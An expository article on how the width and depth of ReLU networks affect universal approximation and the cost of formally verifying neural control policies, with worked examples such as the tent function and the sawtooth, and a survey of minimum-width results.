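# Neural network width and depth, and the size of policies that must be verified

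## Networks, policies and what it means to verify one

An artificial neural network is a function that uses layers of simple units, called neurons, to turn one list of numbers into another. Some networks label images, and others control machines. A network that controls a machine is a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among the safety-critical uses of such networks.

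A neural network's width is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. Width and depth limit which functions the network can compute and affect how many neurons it needs for a given function. They also matter when verifying a policy, because a proof that the policy never acts dangerously has to account for what every neuron does.

### The ReLU network and its dimensions

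A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total z through a fixed activation function. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The neurons stand in hidden layers. Each neuron in the first hidden layer receives the network's input, each neuron in a later one receives the outputs of the layer before, and a final output layer takes weighted sums without applying ReLU again. A network with k hidden layers therefore computes

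f = T_(k+1) ∘ ReLU ∘ T_k ∘ … ∘ ReLU ∘ T_1,

where each T is an affine map (weighted sums plus constants) and ReLU acts on every coordinate separately.

Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, define the width of a ReLU network as the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer and its size as the total number of hidden neurons. A network with hidden layers of 4, 7 and 3 neurons has width 7 and size 14. The number of parameters grows faster than the size, since two fully connected layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 weights between them.

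Authors count depth differently. Arora and colleagues include the output layer, so the network just described has depth 4 for them. *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) counts the same way. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) also counts the input layer, so a network with one hidden layer has three layers. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026), a recent survey, counts only hidden layers. A theorem about "3-layer networks" may therefore concern one, two or three hidden layers, which is a large difference in this subject. From here on, depth means the number of hidden layers, whatever the original paper counted.

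### Flat pieces, and a network small enough to check by hand

The graph of ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. If the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the whole network becomes a single affine function. The inputs that produce a given pattern of signs satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they fill a region with flat sides. There are finitely many patterns, and the pieces join without jumps because ReLU is continuous. *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* (2018) includes a lemma that every ReLU network is a continuous piecewise-linear function, affine on each polyhedron in some division of the input space. A part of the input space on which the network is a single affine function is called a linear region.

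Arora and colleagues proved the converse, that every continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces can be computed by some ReLU network. For functions with a single output, the two classes are therefore the same.

The smallest interesting example has one input and two neurons:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), for x between 0 and 1.

Telgarsky (2015) used this function in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* and called it the mirror map, though others call it the tent. His version applies one more ReLU to the whole expression, which keeps the output at zero outside the interval from 0 to 1 and changes nothing inside it.

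For x up to 1/2, the second neuron outputs zero and t(x) = 2x. For x above 1/2, both neurons are active and t(x) = 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0.

The output never exceeds 1. On the left piece x is at most 1/2, so 2x is at most 1. On the right piece x is at least 1/2, so 2 − 2x is at most 1. These two cases prove the bound for infinitely many inputs, and automated verifiers produce proofs of the same kind. Only the second neuron causes the split, because the first neuron's input, x, is never negative on this interval, while the second's, x − 1/2, takes both signs. Verification researchers call a neuron whose input can take both signs unstable. With u unstable neurons there may be as many as 2^u cases.

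### One hidden layer can approximate anything, at an unstated price

The tent is already piecewise linear, but most functions that an engineer might want are curved, and a ReLU network can only approximate them. How closely a single hidden layer can approximate a function was an open question until the end of the 1980s. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) answered it for continuous sigmoidal neurons, whose output tends to 0 for very negative inputs and to 1 for very positive ones. For any continuous function on the n-dimensional unit cube and any tolerance ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer of these neurons stays within ε of the function at every point of the cube. This is the classical universal approximation theorem. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved a closely related result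 in the same year, and *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) extended the theorem to every continuous activation that is bounded and not constant.

ReLU is not bounded, but the difference ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, so a pair of ReLU neurons can replace one sigmoidal neuron. Leshno and colleagues then showed that, under mild regularity conditions, every activation except a polynomial suffices. Polynomials fail because a weighted sum of neurons whose activation is a polynomial of degree k is also a polynomial of degree at most k, however many neurons are added. Leshno and colleagues also showed that the constant inside each neuron matters. Sine neurons without one can produce only odd functions, so they can never approximate a cosine.

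None of these theorems gives the number of neurons needed. Cybenko's proof is by contradiction. If one-layer networks could not approximate some continuous function, there would be a nonzero signed measure (a distribution of positive and negative weight over the cube) against which every neuron integrates to zero. Making the neurons steeper and steeper turns them into indicators of half-spaces, and from this Cybenko deduced that the measure is zero everywhere, which is a contradiction. The proof shows that a network exists but does not construct one. Cybenko suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", because the difficulty of approximation tends to grow very rapidly with the number of inputs.

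Mukherjee and Talukdar use a crude construction to show that about C/ε neurons with a step activation can approximate a function on [0,1] to within ε if its slope never exceeds C. The construction cuts the interval into equal parts, and each neuron adds one step. The tent has slope 2, so an error of 0.01 takes 200 step neurons, although two ReLU neurons compute the tent exactly. A similar construction for d inputs, with ReLU neurons in two hidden layers, divides the cube into cells of side δ and needs on the order of (1/δ)^d neurons. At δ = 0.1 that is roughly ten neurons for one input and a million for six. These counts are for one method, and a cleverer network may be far smaller. The survey also presents a 1993 theorem by Barron, under which m neurons can approximate a function with a suitably tame Fourier transform so that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, whatever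 the number of inputs. This bounds the average error over the inputs, not the error at each one.

### Why a small average error does not make a policy safe

A network can match a target function in several senses. Exact representation means equality at every input, as with the tent. Uniform approximation within ε, which Cybenko proved, means that the error is at most ε at every input. Approximation on average means only that the error, or some power of it, is small when integrated over the inputs. Hornik proved universality in both the uniform and the average sense, and said that the choice between them depends on the application. Some applications require good performance on all inputs at once, while in others the inputs are treated as random and the typical case matters. Pu and colleagues use the average error, so their theorems on width are not directly comparable with Cybenko's.

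A uniform error bound matters for safety because it carries a guarantee over from an ideal controller f to the network that approximates it, as long as f meets the guarantee with enough margin. For example, if f never outputs more than 0.9 and the network stays within 0.1 of f everywhere, then the network never outputs more than 1.

A small average error does not guarantee a small error at every input. Adding a narrow spike to the tent, centred at x = 1/2 with height 10 and base 0.0002, takes two more ReLU neurons and a change to one weight. The area under the spike is 0.001, so the new network differs from the tent by only a thousandth on average, yet it outputs 11 at x = 1/2. Narrowing the spike further can make the average error arbitrarily small while the output at 1/2 stays at 11. Limiting the steepness of the error would help, because a tall bump would then have to be wide. With many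 inputs, though, even a gently sloping bump may fill a tiny share of the input space.

Cybenko noticed the same problem for decisions, where the target jumps from one value to another, such as from braking to not braking. A continuous network must get some points near the boundary wrong. He proved that the total volume of misclassified points can be made arbitrarily small, but noted that this "does not guarantee their location". For a single closed region, he showed that the errors can be confined to a thin strip just outside it, so an engineer knows where they can occur and can plan around them.

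The average error also depends on which observations it is taken over. A policy's actions help determine which observations it meets next, so a low average error on recorded data may be weak evidence of how accurate the policy is in the states its actions lead to.

### The closed loop

A policy and its environment, running together, form a closed loop: the policy observes the state and acts, the action changes the state, and the policy observes again. Akinwande and colleagues call this a neural feedback system, while other authors speak of neural feedback loops or neural network control systems, as *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes. In the discrete-time form of Akinwande and colleagues, the next state is

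x + (F(x) + B u(x) + e) δ.

Here u is the network, F describes how the system moves by itself, B translates actions into their effect on the state, e is a disturbance from a permitted set, and δ is the length of a time step. Safety consists of an avoid property, which requires that no trajectory from the allowed initial states enters the unsafe set, and a reach property, which requires that every trajectory gets to the goal within the time limit.

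Open-loop verification checks the network in isolation. It can settle a closed-loop question, but often does not. Suppose the tent function t represents the entire loop, controller and environment together, so that the next state is t(x). Since t maps [0,1] into itself, a single check proves that a state starting in that interval never leaves it. Now suppose the initial states run from 0 to 0.1 and the unsafe states from 0.9 to 1. The possible states run from 0 to 0.2 after one step, from 0 to 0.4 after two, and from 0 to 0.8 after three, so none of them is unsafe. On the fourth step the system can fail, since a state starting at 1/16 passes through 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 and reaches 1. To find this failure, a verifier has to follow the loop through all four steps, which amounts to examining a network four times as deep. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) treats the closed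 loop this way, as one block applied repeatedly.

### The verification question

Open-loop and closed-loop problems share one form. Given a function f, a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, is there an x in X such that f(x) lies in Y? For the tent, X was the interval from 0 to 1 and Y was everything above 1. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) gives the usual terms: the answer is SAT (satisfiable) if such an input exists and UNSAT if none does. UNSAT is the desired result, since it means that every allowed input has an acceptable output. If the answer is SAT, the verifier can return the input it found as a counterexample. A list of linear inequalities usually defines each set. A common query checks whether a slight disturbance of an input can change the decision, with X a small box around one data point and Y the outputs that amount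 to a wrong decision.

Testing establishes less than verification because each test checks only one input vector, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out. For example, the claim that the tent's output never exceeds 0.999 is false only for inputs between 0.4995 and 0.5005, a thousandth of the interval. A hundred random tests would all miss that range about nine times in ten. A verifier that splits the problem into the tent's two pieces finds the failure immediately.

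A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the network is safe. An incomplete verifier may stop without an answer. Even a sound and complete verifier will not detect a danger that the engineer forgot to include in Y, or one that arises only in situations outside X.

### From the task to the cost of a proof

The width and depth of a policy's network affect its safety, and they depend on the task. A control task requires a particular function from observations to actions, or at least one from a set of suitable functions, and that function determines the network's minimum size. Arora and colleagues proved that with one input and one hidden layer, a function with p linear pieces needs at least p − 1 neurons, since each neuron can bend the graph at only one point. Over all real numbers, the expression for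 t has three pieces (it is zero to the left of 0), so its two neurons are the fewest possible in one hidden layer.

Size and shape then affect how much computation the proof takes, through the number of unstable neurons and how they combine. This link is looser than the previous one, because a verifier works on the network that training produced, which may be much larger than necessary, and two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to check. Narrow networks can also be hard to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) places the point where verification becomes hard at roughly the width where networks begin to be expressive at all.

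## How wide a network must be to approximate any function

The universal approximation theorems of 1989 fix the depth at one hidden layer and let the width grow without limit. The opposite question is how narrow a network can be if its depth can grow without limit. This minimum width depends mainly on the number of inputs, n, and the number of outputs, m.

### Four neurons more than the number of inputs

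Lu, Pu and colleagues (2017) proved an early theorem of this kind in *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks*. The theorem covers every function f from n-dimensional space to the real numbers whose absolute value has a finite integral. For any such f and any tolerance ε > 0, some ReLU network with at most n + 4 neurons in each layer computes a function F with ∫|f − F| dx < ε, where the integral runs over the whole space.

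The proof first approximates f by a finite sum of functions, each constant on one n-dimensional box and zero elsewhere, like a bar in a bar chart. It then constructs a network that adds these bars one at a time, using a block of 4n + 1 layers for each. Every layer has n + 4 neurons, and the neuron in each position keeps the same role throughout.

The first n neurons of each layer copy the input forward, because each block needs the original coordinates and a layer receives only the previous layer's outputs. ReLU would set negative coordinates to zero, so the first layer adds a constant to each coordinate, large enough to make it positive throughout the region of interest.

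Two more neurons hold the running total, because a single ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number. One adds up the bars above zero, the other adds up the bars below zero, and the output layer subtracts the second total from the first.

The last two neurons build the current bar. Call them the shaper and the helper. With one input, a bar that runs from a to b, and a ramp of width r just inside each end, they take four layers:

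1. The shaper holds the value 1, and the helper computes ReLU(x − (b − r)).
2. The shaper becomes ReLU(1 − helper/r), which is 1 up to b − r and falls to 0 at b. The helper becomes ReLU(x − a).
3. The shaper keeps its value. The helper becomes ReLU(1 − helper/r), which is 1 up to a and 0 from a + r onwards.
4. The shaper subtracts the helper and applies ReLU. The result is 1 between a + r and b − r and 0 outside the interval from a to b, with a ramp at each end.

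The network repeats the four steps for each remaining input, starting from the shape it already has instead of from 1, and so cuts away everything outside the box in that direction too. After 4n layers, the shaper is 1 on most of the box and 0 outside it. One more layer multiplies this value by the height of the bar, adds the result to one of the running totals and resets the two working neurons.

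The bar is wrong only in its ramps. If each ramp takes up a share δ of the box's side, the ramps fill 1 − (1 − 2δ)^n of the box's volume, where n is the number of inputs. With five inputs, that is 9.6% for δ = 0.01 and 1% for δ = 0.001. Narrowing the ramps can make the average error arbitrarily small, but inside a ramp the network can still be wrong by almost the full height of the bar.

### How a narrow layer loses a direction

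Suppose a network has n inputs and no layer has more than n − 1 neurons. The first layer then computes at most n − 1 weighted sums of the inputs, so the input can always move in some direction without changing any of them. Later layers depend only on these sums, so the output cannot change either, however many layers follow. For example, with two inputs and width 1, the first neuron computes ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c), and the output is constant along every line on which w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is constant.

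Another theorem of Lu and colleagues gives a lower bound on the error. Let f be a continuous function on the cube [−1,1]^n that is not constant along any direction. Then there is a single number ε* > 0 such that, for every ReLU network F of width n − 1 or less, the integral of |f − F| over the cube is at least ε*. This is because each network's output is constant along some direction, and the possible directions form the surface of a ball. The smallest error possible for each direction varies continuously over that surface and is never zero, so it has a positive minimum.

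A network of width exactly n can preserve all the coordinates as long as every neuron is active. When a first-layer neuron outputs zero, the input can move along some line without changing the outputs of the other n − 1 neurons. In at least one direction along that line, the inactive neuron also stays at zero, so the network's output F is constant along a ray. If that constant is not zero, F also stays bounded away from zero in a tube around the ray, because a ReLU network has limited steepness. The tube has infinite volume, so the integral of |F| is infinite.

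Lu and colleagues carried this argument through all the layers and concluded that a network of width n or less either is zero everywhere or has an infinite integral. So if f is integrable and nonzero on a set of positive measure, the error ∫|f − F| over the whole space is either ∫|f| or infinite, and no such network approximates f better than one that always outputs zero.

This result has limited bearing on policies, because its proof relies on rays of infinite length and sensors report values from bounded ranges. On a cube, these theorems rule out width n − 1 and show that width n + 4 is enough, but they don't settle widths n through n + 3.

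### The exact threshold for one output

Hanin showed in *Universal Function Approximation by Deep Neural Nets with Bounded Width* (2017) that width n + 2 is enough to approximate any continuous function of n inputs, and n + 1 is enough for convex ones. In *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* (2017), Hanin and Sellke then proved that n + 1 is the smallest width at which ReLU networks can uniformly approximate every continuous function with one output on the n-dimensional cube.

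Their network carries the n inputs forward and uses one further neuron to hold a provisional answer y. Each layer replaces y with the larger or the smaller of y and some affine function ℓ of the inputs. A single ReLU is enough for this, since

max(y, ℓ) = ℓ + ReLU(y − ℓ) and min(y, ℓ) = ℓ − ReLU(ℓ − y).

The construction starts with a ball small enough that a constant approximates f well enough on it, then enlarges the region by one small corner at a time. To correct the approximation near a new corner A, the network forces y into the range between f(A) − ℓ and f(A) + ℓ, where ℓ is zero at A and grows with distance from it. This keeps y close to f(A) near A, while the range farther away is wide enough that the correction never pushes the error above ε in the region already covered.

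A network with n inputs and m outputs keeps a provisional value for each output, so width n + m is enough. Hanin and Sellke placed the minimum width for several outputs between n + 1 and n + m.

The tent function from the previous section has one input and needs exactly the threshold width of 2. A ReLU network of width 1 is a chain of functions that never change direction, so its output can only rise or only fall as the input increases. Since the tent goes from 0 up to 1 and back to 0, any such network differs from it by at least 1/2 at some input.

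These thresholds apply only to networks in which each layer feeds only the next. Hanin and Sellke pointed out that width 1 is enough with skip connections, which let a layer also receive the outputs of earlier layers. One can rearrange a network with a single wide hidden layer so that each of its neurons becomes a separate layer, connected directly to the input and the output.

### Why width n fails, in a picture with two inputs

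Hanin and Sellke's proof that width n is too small rests on the shape of contour lines, the lines along which a function is constant. Take the bowl

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1/2)² + (x₂ − 1/2)².

The function f is 0 at the centre of the unit square and 1/4 on the circle of radius 1/2 around it, which will be the rim. The contour lines of f are closed rings, and f equals 1/8 on the ring about 0.35 from the centre.

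A ReLU network of width 2 cannot reproduce these rings. Consider the inputs at which every neuron in every layer is active. They form a convex set, and on that set the network is affine. At any other input some neuron is off, and the contour line through that input runs off to infinity, for the same reason that a switched-off neuron produced an endless ray above. (Hanin and Sellke first nudge the weights slightly to exclude degenerate cases.)

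If the whole ring where f is 1/8 lies in the convex set, so does the centre. The network is affine on that set, so its value at the centre is the average of its values at two opposite points of the ring. Since f is 0 at the centre and 1/8 at both points, the network must be wrong by at least 1/16 at one of the three. If instead some point of the ring lies outside the convex set, the network's contour line through that point runs to infinity and must cross the rim. The network then has the same value at a point where f is 1/8 and a point where f is 1/4, so it is again wrong by at least 1/16 at one of them. The argument holds for any number of layers, so adding layers cannot bring the worst error below 1/16. The same bound holds for n inputs and width n.

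*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) gives a different proof that covers every continuous monotonic activation, meaning one that never switches between rising and falling. It shows that a width-2 network cannot approximate a function of two inputs that is 0 at a point and 1 on a closed loop around it. An invertible affine map keeps the loop around the point, and a monotonic activation cannot move the point through the loop without making them collide. An affine map that is not invertible flattens the plane onto a line or a single point, which makes the point coincide with part of the loop. Once they coincide, no later layer can separate them. If they never coincide, the loop still surrounds the point at the output layer, and no straight line can have the point on one side and the whole loop on the other, as the output layer requires. With a third neuron,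 the network can lift the point out of the plane and away from the loop.

A network can also escape by folding the plane, as the absolute value does. A ReLU layer with a skip connection can make this fold, since |x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x). Ren and Lim trained a width-2 network with skip connections to separate a disc from a ring around it, and the network learned the fold. They also trained width-3 networks to tell apart points on two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space. Across 30 random starts and a range of depths, the best plain ReLU network classified 92.8% of the points correctly. Networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips before it rises, reached 100% at depths from 5 to 12.

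### Several outputs, and the difference between average and uniform error

With several outputs, the obvious construction keeps all the inputs and provisional outputs in every layer, which takes n + m neurons per layer. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, avoided this by packing the input into one number. The first part of their network rounds each coordinate to a fixed number of binary digits and joins the digits, so that 0.101 and 0.011 become 0.101011. The second part turns this code into a code for the desired output, and the third unpacks it. The three parts need widths of n + 1, 2 and m, and because they run in sequence, the network only has to be as wide as the widest part. Park and colleagues proved that max(n + 1, m) is the exact minimum width for ReLU networks when error is averaged over the whole space.

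On a cube, the minimum width is sometimes one neuron smaller. Kim, Min and Park (2023) proved in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* that the threshold for average error there is max(n, m, 2). Their encoder repeatedly applies a block of width n that leaves the points on one side of a plane fixed and pushes the others onto the plane. After enough pushes, most of each small piece of the cube has collapsed to a single point with its own code. The rest of the piece may end up with any code, so the output there may be unrelated to the target. The construction can make this remainder as small as desired but cannot remove it.

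The lower bound holds for three reasons. A network narrower than n ignores changes to the input along at least one direction. If it is narrower than m, its outputs all lie in a flat subset of the output space with fewer than m dimensions. A ReLU network of width 1 can compute only monotonic functions.

For the two-input bowl, width 2 is enough to make the average error as small as desired, but the error is always at least 1/16 at some point. One way to picture this is a thin channel of wrong values running from inside the bowl to its rim, through which the network's contour lines leave the bowl. Narrowing the channel lowers the average error but does not reduce the error inside it.

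Having several outputs can also increase the width needed for uniform approximation. Park and colleagues found that ReLU networks with one input and two outputs need width 3 for uniform approximation, although width 2 is enough to make the average error small. Kim and colleagues generalised this result, showing that networks with n inputs and m outputs need a width of at least m + 1 for uniform approximation whenever n < m ≤ 2n.

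The case of one input and two outputs shows why. Such a function traces a curve in the plane as the input goes from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues choose a curve that first runs along the horizontal axis from 1 to −1 and later along the vertical axis from −1 to 1, so it crosses itself at the origin. Any continuous curve that stays within 1/3 of it must also cross itself. But a ReLU network of width 2 is a limit of networks whose layers are all one-to-one, and those networks cannot produce a curve that crosses itself, so no network of width 2 can approximate the chosen curve that closely.

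Letting some neurons use a step function can remove part of the gap between average and uniform error. Park and colleagues' encoder has to round numbers, and rounding involves jumps, which a ReLU network can only approximate with steep ramps. With step functions, the rounding is exact and max(n + 1, m) becomes the threshold for uniform error too.

### Thresholds for other activations

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a fixed factor instead of setting them to zero. In *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* (2022), Cai proved that the minimum width for leaky ReLU networks is max(n, m, 2) when error is averaged over a bounded region. Kim and colleagues later obtained the same value for ReLU and several smooth variants. Cai also showed that no activation function can lower the minimum width below max(n, m).

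*Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to a much larger family of activation functions, which includes the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the sine. The condition is that a chain of single neurons can approximate both the identity and a step function. An S-shaped activation can approximate a step function because applying it repeatedly, with suitable scaling, drives every starting value towards one of two fixed points. Polynomials of degree two or more also meet the condition. Leshno and colleagues showed that polynomial activations are not enough with one hidden layer, but each additional layer raises the degree of the polynomial that the network computes.

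The minimum width for uniform approximation is less settled. Li, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Width of Leaky-ReLU Neural Networks for Uniform Universal Approximation*, express the leaky ReLU threshold as max(n, m) plus the number of extra dimensions needed to approximate continuous functions by smooth invertible maps. Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, show that Hanin and Sellke's range from n + 1 to n + m also holds for leaky ReLU and for smooth variants such as ELU, SELU and softplus. For ELU and SELU, they find that the threshold is exactly 2n + 1 when there are twice as many outputs as inputs. *New advances in universal approximation with neural networks of minimal width* (2024) lists the exact uniform threshold for ReLU as an open question.

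The table collects the main results, with the values for five inputs and five outputs in the fourth column.

| Error | Inputs | Activation | Threshold (5 in, 5 out) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Whole space | ReLU | max(n + 1, m) (6) | Park and colleagues |
| Average | Cube | ReLU | max(n, m, 2) (5) | Kim and colleagues |
| Average | Cube | Leaky ReLU | max(n, m, 2) (5) | Cai |
| Average | Cube | Sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent | max(n, m, 2) (5) | Shin and colleagues |
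| Uniform | Cube | ReLU, one output | n + 1 (does not apply) | Hanin and Sellke |
| Uniform | Cube | ReLU, several outputs | from n + 1 to n + m (6 to 10) | Hanin and Sellke |
| Uniform | Cube | Leaky ReLU, ELU, SELU, softplus | from n + 1 to n + m (6 to 10) | Yang and colleagues |
| Uniform | Cube | ReLU and step together | max(n + 1, m) (6) | Park and colleagues |
| Uniform | Bounded regions | Any continuous monotonic | at least n + 1 (at least 6) | Ren and Lim |

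### A policy with five inputs and five outputs

Five neurons per layer are enough for a ReLU policy that takes five measurements and scores five actions, if the measurements come from bounded ranges and only the average error matters. If the error must be small for every input, the minimum width is known only to be between 6 and 10. A layer of 10 neurons can hold both the five inputs and five provisional scores.

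The minimum width may be at the upper end of the range, n + m. With one input and two outputs, it is exactly 3. With two inputs and two outputs, it is 4, according to a 2023 result by Hwang that Yang and colleagues list. Both values equal n + m. For leaky ReLU, Mukherjee and Talukdar give a formula, attributed to Li and colleagues, that would make the minimum 6 for five inputs and five outputs. But the same formula gives 3 for two inputs and two outputs, where Hwang's value for leaky ReLU is also 4, so it can't be relied on when there are several outputs.

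The uniform threshold is the one that matters for safety. Suppose the policy takes the action with the highest score, and an ideal controller's best score always exceeds the others by at least some fixed gap. If a network's scores differ from the ideal ones by less than half that gap everywhere, it always chooses the same action. Width-5 networks cannot match every controller this closely. If a score should be low near some target state and higher in every direction around it, like the bowl, a width-5 ReLU network of any depth may have too large an error somewhere.

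The threshold is the width that suffices for every function, so a particular policy may need much less. For example, a policy that applies the tent to one measurement and ignores the other four needs only two neurons.

These thresholds all assume unlimited depth and don't specify how deep the network has to be. No fixed combination of width and depth can approximate every function. For instance, a network with six neurons in each of ten layers has at most 2^60 patterns of active and inactive neurons, so it cannot approximate a function that oscillates often enough.

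The networks in these proofs are very deep. The construction of Lu and colleagues uses 21 layers per box for a function of five inputs. Cutting each input's range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, so the network needs 2.1 million layers of nine neurons, or about 19 million neurons, for a single output. Its narrowness would not make it easier to verify. For functions of limited steepness, Hanin and Sellke's upper bound on depth grows in proportion to (1/ε)^(n+1), where ε is the tolerance and n is the number of inputs. With five inputs, halving the tolerance multiplies this bound by 64. These are upper bounds from particular constructions, and many functions can be approximated with far smaller networks.

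A network at the threshold width may also be hard to train. Ren and Lim trained ReLU networks of depth 5 to separate ten pairs of linked spheres in seven-dimensional space, with 15 runs at each width. In theory, width 7 is too narrow and width 8 is enough if the depth is unlimited, but average accuracy was no higher at width 8 (86.7%) than at width 7 (87.9%). It rose to 95.4% at width 14 and 99.6% at width 35, which is five times the number of inputs.

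## How much size is saved by adding depth or width

The number of neurons a network needs to compute or approximate a function depends on how they are divided between width and depth. The tent function t gives the simplest example of depth saving many neurons.

### The sawtooth

Applying the tent function t twice gives t(t(x)). As x goes from 0 to 1/2, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so t(t(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, t(x) falls back to 0 and t(t(x)) traces a second tent. The result has two teeth and four linear pieces. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so n applications produce a sawtooth with 2^n pieces. A network can compute this sawtooth with n hidden layers of two neurons each, because each layer only has to apply the tent once.

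A single hidden layer of m neurons gives at most m + 1 pieces, so each extra neuron adds at most one piece instead of multiplying the number of pieces. For n = 10, the sawtooth has 1,024 pieces. The deep network computes it with 20 neurons, while one hidden layer needs at least 1,023.

Most of this saving comes from the second layer. Applying the tent function five times in sequence makes a sawtooth with 32 pieces, which one layer of 32 neurons can also compute. Two such layers in sequence produce all 1,024 pieces with 64 neurons. Five layers of four neurons produce them with 20 neurons, the same number as the ten layers of two.

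### Why a shallow network cannot even come close

An approximation does not have to reproduce every tooth of a sawtooth function, so counting pieces is not enough to determine how well a shallow network can approximate it. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) instead counts how often a graph crosses the height 1/2.

The sawtooth with 1,024 pieces crosses the horizontal line at height 1/2 1,024 times, which divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,025 stretches where the sawtooth is alternately below and above the line. A network with 100 neurons in one hidden layer has at most 101 pieces, and each can cross the line only once, so its graph changes sides at most 101 times. Because the sawtooth keeps alternating between those changes, the network is on the wrong side in at least 411 of the stretches. There, its error is at least the sawtooth's distance from the line. The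 sawtooth and the line enclose a triangle in each of these stretches, and adding up the triangles' areas gives an average error of at least 0.1 over the whole interval. For comparison, a network that always outputs 1/2 has an average error of 0.25.

Telgarsky's theorem extends this argument to networks with several layers. For every whole number k ≥ 1, there is a function that a ReLU network can compute with 2k³ + 8 hidden layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons. Every ReLU network with fewer than k hidden layers and fewer than 2^k neurons approximates this function with an average error of at least 1/64. The function is a sawtooth made by composing k³ + 4 tent functions, and it can have any number of additional inputs that don't affect its output.

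The exponential gap opens slowly. At k = 10 the deep network has 3,012 neurons, and the theorem only rules out shallow networks with fewer than 1,024. The lower bound first exceeds the size of the deep network at k = 13. At k = 20 the deep network has 24,012 neurons, and a shallow one needs at least about a million. The deep network's size grows as k³ because the theorem also covers networks with maximum gates and piecewise-polynomial activations. For ReLU alone, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a sharper version in which L² + 2 tents are enough to rule out every network with depth L and 2^L neurons, for all sufficiently large L. At L = 10, the deep network would have 204 neurons and the shallow one 1,024.

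These sawtooths are also extremely steep, with a slope of 2^n for n tents. A sawtooth of 102 tents goes from 0 to 1 when the input changes by 2^−102. No sensor could measure a change that small, and an engineer wouldn't want a controller to react to it.

Depth also helps little when a function has no structure to exploit. Suppose a network has p parameters and l layers, and at least roughly p·l² points, times a logarithmic factor, are labeled at random. Telgarsky proved that, with high probability, no choice of weights classifies more than three quarters of those points correctly. The sawtooth is easy for a deep network because the function repeats the same simple operation.

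### One hidden layer against two

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a much gentler function that separates one hidden layer from two. Its steepness grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, d. For every sufficiently large d, they constructed a function g with values between −2 and 2, and a probability distribution over the inputs, with two properties:

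- A network with two hidden layers, whose width is a constant times d^(19/4), computes g.
- Every network with one hidden layer of at most c·e^(cd) neurons has a mean squared error of at least c, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on d.

The weights may be as large as one likes, and the result also holds for sigmoid and threshold neurons.

The function g depends almost entirely on the distance from the origin. It is positive on some thin concentric spherical shells and negative on others. A network with two hidden layers can approximate g well. The first layer approximates the square of each coordinate. These squares sum to the squared distance, and the second layer applies a function to that sum.

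A network with one hidden layer has to build g from neurons that each vary in only one direction. Eldan and Shamir showed that this takes exponentially many neurons by using the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves of different directions and frequencies. All the waves of one neuron lie along a single line through the origin. Weighting the function by the input distribution thickens that line into a tube, so a layer of k neurons corresponds to k tubes. In high dimensions, these tubes cover only about k·e^(−d) of the surface of a large sphere. But the waves of g spread almost evenly over all directions, because g looks nearly the same from every side. Many of them also have high frequencies, so they lie far from the origin, where the tubes are sparse. Unless k is exponential in d, the network can't reproduce most of these waves.

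The theorem gives little guidance on the size of a particular policy. For 20 inputs, d^(19/4) is already about 1.5 million, and without a value for c, nobody can tell whether the exponential bound is larger.

The distribution of inputs also matters. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, cites a result by Hsu and colleagues that when inputs are spread uniformly over the cube [−1,1]^d, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded steepness to any fixed average accuracy. A policy whose output changes gradually with its observations may therefore do well with one hidden layer, at least on average.

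### Can a narrow network replace a wide one?

Lu and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether some wide networks can be matched only by much larger narrow ones. If the narrow network sometimes had to be exponentially larger, width would matter as much as depth. They proved that it sometimes has to be polynomially larger, but left open whether it ever has to be exponentially larger.

Their theorem concerns networks with n inputs and any whole number k ≥ n + 4. For each k, some network with two hidden layers of width 2k² differs from every network with width at most k^1.5 and at most k + 1 hidden layers. If the narrower network's parameters all lie between −b and b, the integral of the squared difference between the two networks' outputs is at least some ε > 0 that depends on b.

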